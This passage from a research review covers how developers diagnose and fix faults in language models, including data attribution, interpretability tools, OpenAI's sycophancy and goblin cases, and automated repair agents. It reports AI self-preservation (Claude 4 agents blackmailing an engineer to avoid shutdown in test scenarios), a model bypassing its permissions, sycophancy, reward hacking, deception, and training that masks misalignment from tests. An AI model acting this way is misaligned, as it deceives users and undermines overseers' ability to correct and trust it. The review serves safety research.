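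The researchers also argue against subliminal learning as an explanation, because its original form requires the two models to share their initial weights, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash do not. But Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that a hidden preference can pass between unrelated models and survive filtering, so different initial weights don't rule out every kind of hidden signal. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports a similar problem with training data for AI agents. The data passed on a bad disposition from the model that wrote it, even after harmful actions were removed.

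A commenter who had worked on *Phantom Transfer* proposed combining Rosser and Lee's two explanations. In the combined explanation, subtle cues throughout the data strengthen a persona, which brings its other traits with it. One of the researchers thought this reasonable but suspected that *Phantom Transfer* depends on faint differences in meaning that an expert reader might spot. The commenter wondered how anyone could disprove the combined explanation, and nobody has yet run an experiment that would. Google DeepMind's researchers also could not identify which features of the data let the traits return.

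### Why the two OLMo studies disagree

The studies agree about refusal, the one kind of behavior they share. OLMo 2's fault was a loss of refusals, and refusal was the behavior that Rosser and Lee could change by removing examples. Much of the apparent conflict comes from the six other behaviors, which are matters of style, tone and opinion. Almost any answer can display these, but a model can only learn when to refuse from examples that involve something it might refuse.

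The training stage probably matters too. A DPO pair contains two answers to the same prompt, so anything they share, such as a polite tone, largely cancels out, and the remaining differences show fairly clearly what the pair teaches. An SFT example has only one answer, which teaches its tone, format and content all at once. Results on bold text allow a rough comparison of the two stages. Bhalla and colleagues reduced bold text by filtering tokens from DPO data. Rosser and Lee removed bold markers from SFT data and saw no change, although the attempted replication casts doubt on that result.

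OLMo 2's preference data also contained pairs that contradicted each other, which may have made deletion unusually effective. Suppose that 100 pairs favor compliance, 80 equally strong pairs favor refusal, and the model learns whichever behavior more pairs favor. Deleting 40 of the pairs that favor compliance turns a 20-pair majority for compliance into a 20-pair majority for refusal. If all 180 pairs had favored compliance, deleting 40 would have left 140 that favored it and none that favored refusal.

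The choice of attribution method is a less likely explanation, because one of Rosser and Lee's methods was modeled on Goodfire's and failed along with the others. The two methods did differ, though, since SFT data have no rejected answers to subtract.

The size of the experiments may explain some of the difference. Xiao and Aranguri repeated DPO on the full dataset and studied one fault they already knew was large. Rosser and Lee's small run produced a model that gave usable answers only half the time, which could hide a modest benefit from targeted removal. Repeating their tests on a full SFT run, and replacing the top-ranked answers instead of deleting them, would help.

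Rosser and Lee found that retraining took more time and money than any of the attribution methods. A developer could therefore save a good deal of both by first checking whether deleting the suspected examples could work. Starting the earlier checkpoint's answers with a suitable word or two shows whether it already has the behavior, and requires no training. Training once on unrelated data, such as coding problems, shows whether the behavior appears without the suspected examples. If it does, the developer would do better to write replacement answers or look for the source in an earlier stage of training.

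## What investigators relied on in audits and deployed models

Rosser and Lee could retrain OLMo 3 whenever they wanted to test a suspicion about its data. People who investigate commercial models usually start with a strange transcript or a run of complaints and have to decide what to suspect before anyone can fix the model. An explanation could help them decide, even if nobody uses it to edit the model. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has experimented with activation oracles, SAE features and attribution graphs (maps of how features influence one another) for a system card, its report on a new model's test results.

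### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether tools of this kind help someone work out why a model did something. Their pipeline, CHIVE, finds odd behaviors that nobody planted and looks for causes in the prompt:

1. It samples 30 answers to each prompt.
2. A language model reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviors.
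3. An agent runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behavior. Each experiment edits the prompt and measures how much the behavior's frequency changes.
4. A separate judge rates how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

One of these behaviors was a coding error Gemma made in a task about random numbers. The agent attributed the error to the misleading names of some parameters, which implies that renaming them should prevent it.

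Karvonen and colleagues used the results of the agent's experiments as test questions because those results are measurements, whereas the agent's explanations may be wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and estimated the probability that a particular edit would change the behavior. In some runs it could also make five queries about the model's activations, using an activation oracle, an SAE or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words.

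None of the three tools improved on reading the transcript alone. The result was the same for two target models and for predictors from three model families, and attempts to get the predictors to use the tools better didn't change it.

The tools sometimes helped. For Gemma's error, the natural-language autoencoder's output described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed to the parameter names. In other cases, the output missed the relevant information or was misleading. It usually described both the suspected cause and the behavior, which the transcript already showed, but almost never indicated whether one led to the other.

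Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because each had helped in earlier auditing games, in which investigators look for something researchers planted in a model by fine-tuning. Szablewski and colleagues found that the training method strongly affects how easily tools can detect a planted quirk, which may partly explain the difference.

The test covers causes in the prompt, not in the weights or the training data. Anyone who can run the model can get the right answer by editing the prompt and resampling, so the tools matter most when no such experiment is possible. Karvonen and colleagues add that most of their behaviors were simple, and that more sophisticated behaviors, such as writing code to fool a grader, might have clearer internal representations. Still, they don't find it encouraging that the tools failed where the answers were easy to check.

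Karvonen and colleagues quote a claim from a recent system card that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". The claim is reassuring only if the model would have respected its permissions had it not viewed the bypass as legitimate, and reading its activations doesn't test that. Most case studies in Anthropic's system cards also don't report what an investigator would have concluded from the transcript alone, so readers usually can't tell how much the tools added. Karvonen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive.

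The same experiments were more useful as training data. Two Qwen models trained to predict how prompt edits would change their own behavior got much better at it. They also improved on questions about hints planted in a prompt, which their training data did not include.

### Eight experts with a slider

CHIVE's predictors could read activations but not change them. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, gave eight machine-learning researchers and engineers a tool that does both. It lists the SAE features that contributed most to an image classification, with example images for each, and has a slider that rescales a feature's activation $a$:

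$$a' = a(1 + m)$$

Setting $m$ to −1 switches the feature off, and setting it to 1 doubles it.

The participants debugged two faults in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In the first, words written across a picture overrode what the picture showed. In the second, replacing a man with a woman moved the predicted job toward lower-status professions. For each fault, the participants first studied the list of features without the slider. Labarta and colleagues turned the slider on once the participants had formed a hypothesis or stopped making progress.

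All eight participants corrected both faults, averaging 2.1 attempts for the first and 1.5 for the second. Seven worked mainly by switching off suspicious features. Six said afterward that they trusted an explanation because they had seen the model respond to a change, whereas before using the slider some had trusted explanations that sounded plausible.

"Corrected" here means that the model's answer changed on the image the participant was viewing. Nobody checked whether the same slider setting helped or harmed other images, though several participants raised this concern. In three of the 16 repairs, the participant had not identified the responsible feature. One participant fixed the first fault on the fourth attempt without noticing what was wrong with the model, and only one of the eight understood what the slider did to the activation. A successful repair therefore doesn't show that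 the explanation guided it, since a person who keeps moving sliders may eventually find a setting that gives the right answer.

Interviews like these can show how people reason and where a tool confuses them, but they are a poor way to estimate how often the tool works. Even if the participants had been a random sample of practitioners, eight successes out of eight would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 63% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). Labarta and colleagues also had no group that worked without the slider. Both faults were visible in the images, and one participant asked for a case they "genuinely could not figure out" on their own. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice may explain why the second task took fewer attempts.

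### The sycophantic GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts and encourage their anger and impulsive decisions. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

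The investigators had only a few possible causes to consider because they knew what had changed since the previous version. Neither statement mentions features inside the model or a search for the responsible training examples. OpenAI also doesn't report retraining the model without the new reward, and it called its diagnosis an "early assessment".

OpenAI's repair didn't depend on the diagnosis. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Like Google's block on the word "gorilla", the rollback was fast but indiscriminate, and it also removed whatever the update had improved. OpenAI didn't publish a fix rate.

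OpenAI could hardly have calculated one at the time, because its pre-release tests did not measure sycophancy. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported figures three months later. OpenAI had scored the sycophancy of answers to realistic conversations and used the score as a reward signal in training GPT-5. In testing, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model, a reduction of 64%. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. These reductions are relative to GPT-4o after OpenAI had rolled back the faulty update, so they don't measure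 the repair of that update. OpenAI doesn't say whether the same grader supplied both the reward and the test scores.

This repair resembles Bhalla and colleagues' reward shaping, but OpenAI describes scoring the model's answers rather than its activations. A developer can train against a fault this way without knowing where it came from.

### Where the goblins came from

In its second case, OpenAI actually searched for a cause. Its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit in several steps. Bhalla and colleagues later planted the same habit in a test model.

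After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175%. The pattern became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at which users were seeing it. Users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. By these figures, the average Nerdy answer contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average answer to other users.

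OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward for a nerdy style tended to be higher for answers with those words. This is a simpler version of Bhalla and colleagues' comparison of accepted and rejected answers. It didn't need an SAE because OpenAI could count the words directly.

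The reward applied only to answers given under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of creatures also increased in other answers. OpenAI tracked both kinds of answer during training and found that goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. It had also reused answers from reinforcement learning as SFT examples, which probably reinforced the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further investigation added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

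OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex for GPT-5.5 to avoid the subject. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* reports that OpenAI explained the behavior publicly after WIRED reported on that instruction.

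The diagnosis is persuasive because the distribution across users, the reward scores and the training curves all point to the same source. The evidence for the repair is much weaker. OpenAI reports no fix rate for removing the reward or filtering the data, separately or together. The filter may not have worked, since deleting the relevant examples hardly changed the behavior in Google DeepMind's experiments with Gemini.

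### What a comparison group would add

A comparison group in these cases would be a second model trained the same way but without the repair. Without one, a drop in the bad behavior may come from any other difference between the old and new models. Suppose OpenAI had also trained a GPT-5 without the sycophancy reward, and that model had scored 0.080. The reward would then have reduced sycophancy from 0.080 to 0.052, a fix rate of 35%, and the rest of the 64% would have come from other improvements.

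OpenAI knew that it had added a reward based on user ratings and that the model had become sycophantic. This did not show that the reward was the cause, because the same update had also changed the model's memory and training data. Retraining the model with one change left out at a time would have separated their effects, but this is expensive for a commercial model, and a company that needs to calm its users within days will not wait for the results.

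We also can't tell from a developer's account whether a different kind of explanation would have led to a better repair. OpenAI might have found the goblin reward sooner by examining features inside the model, or might have spent weeks on it without success. Developers also choose which investigations to publish. They may write about a puzzling fault with a neat solution because it makes a good article, and never report a search that found nothing, so we can't use published cases to estimate how often either approach succeeds.

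### Filling a gap in Claude's safety training

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) provide more of the missing comparisons in *Teaching Claude Why*, because they trained several versions of a model on different data. The fault was agentic misalignment, in which Claude 4 models acting as autonomous agents in fictional scenarios sometimes did serious harm to protect their goals, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. When Anthropic first described this behavior, it knew of no cases in real use.

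Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible causes. Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behavior, training on other tasks might have generalized badly, or the safety training might have had a gap. They concluded that the gap was mostly to blame. Nearly all the safety data was ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. When acting as an agent, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining about AI characters, many of whom behave badly in science fiction.

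Several results support this view. The model misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Misalignment fell during further safety training, which counts against the idea that this training caused it. Further training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misalignment, even though none of the stories was about blackmail. As with Bob's missing photographs, attribution scores would not have revealed the gap.

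The obvious fix was to train on cases like the test. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, and kept only the answers in which it declined to do so. They then tried to improve the answers by generating them with added instructions about values, which they removed before training. These answers discussed the ethics of the situation more openly. In another dataset, the user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice. The table gives the average misalignment of Claude Sonnet 4 across three test scenarios.

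| Additional training data | Tokens | Misaligned | Fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% | – |
| Test-like cases, AI declines | 30 million | 15% | 32% |
| Test-like cases, AI also reasons about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% | about 86% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% | about 95% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% | about 95% |

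Training on test-like cases improved results on the test but did not reduce misalignment in a separate automated audit that covers a wider range of situations. The advice data gave the best overall result on that audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the scenario. But in situations unlike its training data, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such cases. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can hide misalignment by making the test less able to detect it.

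The reason the advice data worked so well is less clear. Claude rewrote every answer in it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra data. Kutasov and colleagues describe no such rewriting for the test-like cases, so the advantage may come from better answers as well as different situations. Applying the same rewriting to both datasets would separate the two effects.

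Documents about the constitution also helped. In another experiment, these documents and stories about admirable AIs together cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues used neither attribution scores nor an account of the model's internals, and they say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work. Their diagnosis still helped them decide what kind of data to add.

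### Automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) largely replaces diagnosis with trial and error. For each of ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature and propose training methods. They test each method by training a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents see each other's results and continue for up to 48 hours. They are not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use data from the tests.

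On each benchmark, a method's score is the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

$$\frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

This equals the fix rate if the benchmark score is one minus the rate of bad behavior. Chen and colleagues take the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five benchmarks, so improvements of 80% and 20% count as 40%, and the result is zero if any benchmark doesn't improve.

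Chen and colleagues show that the best methods achieved 96% for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), 82% for deception and 67% for jailbreaks, but only 26% for sycophancy. Each figure is the best of many attempts, about 150 for most faults, so luck inflates it somewhat. On a benchmark the agents never saw, which is a fairer test, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten faults.

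Multi-turn conversations with an automated auditor gave more mixed results. The auditor's scores run from 1 to 10, and lower scores are safer. For prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that a model processes), the best method lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86% of the way to the minimum. For deception, it lowered the score from 7.5 to about 5.7, only 28% of the way, despite the 82% improvement on the benchmarks. A method from the middle of the deception ranking did just as well in the audit.

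Training against a narrow test failed here too. When the agents worked on only one prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method achieved 71% on it, but 2% and −12% on two others. This agrees with Kutasov and colleagues' findings and suggests that using several different tests partly fixes the problem.

Every winning repair method lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test, by 9.5 to 12 points for five faults. The check for damage did not reject these methods because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. In longer runs that tried to repair ten faults together in larger models, most of the highest-scoring methods failed a separate check because they made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

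Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults. For each fault, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea but could not test or revise their ideas, so the comparison mainly shows the value of trying many methods. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest.

In a trial closer to commercial use, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% score was the best of more than 50 attempts, all measured by the same audit.

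None of this required establishing why the models misbehaved, but the agents used some interpretability tools. Chen and colleagues found that 24% of the 1,601 proposed methods included activation steering. For sycophancy, the winning method steered a copy of the model away from a sycophantic direction and trained the original to imitate the copy. When the agents could use only supervised fine-tuning on data of their choice, their best result for sycophancy was 4.5%. It rose to 18.7% when they could also train the model to imitate its own answers, and to 26.4% when they could use any method.

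Chen and colleagues credit steering with much of the last increase. But each figure comes from a single run, and the final condition also allowed other techniques. Repeating the search several times with steering forbidden and the other techniques still allowed would show how much steering contributed.
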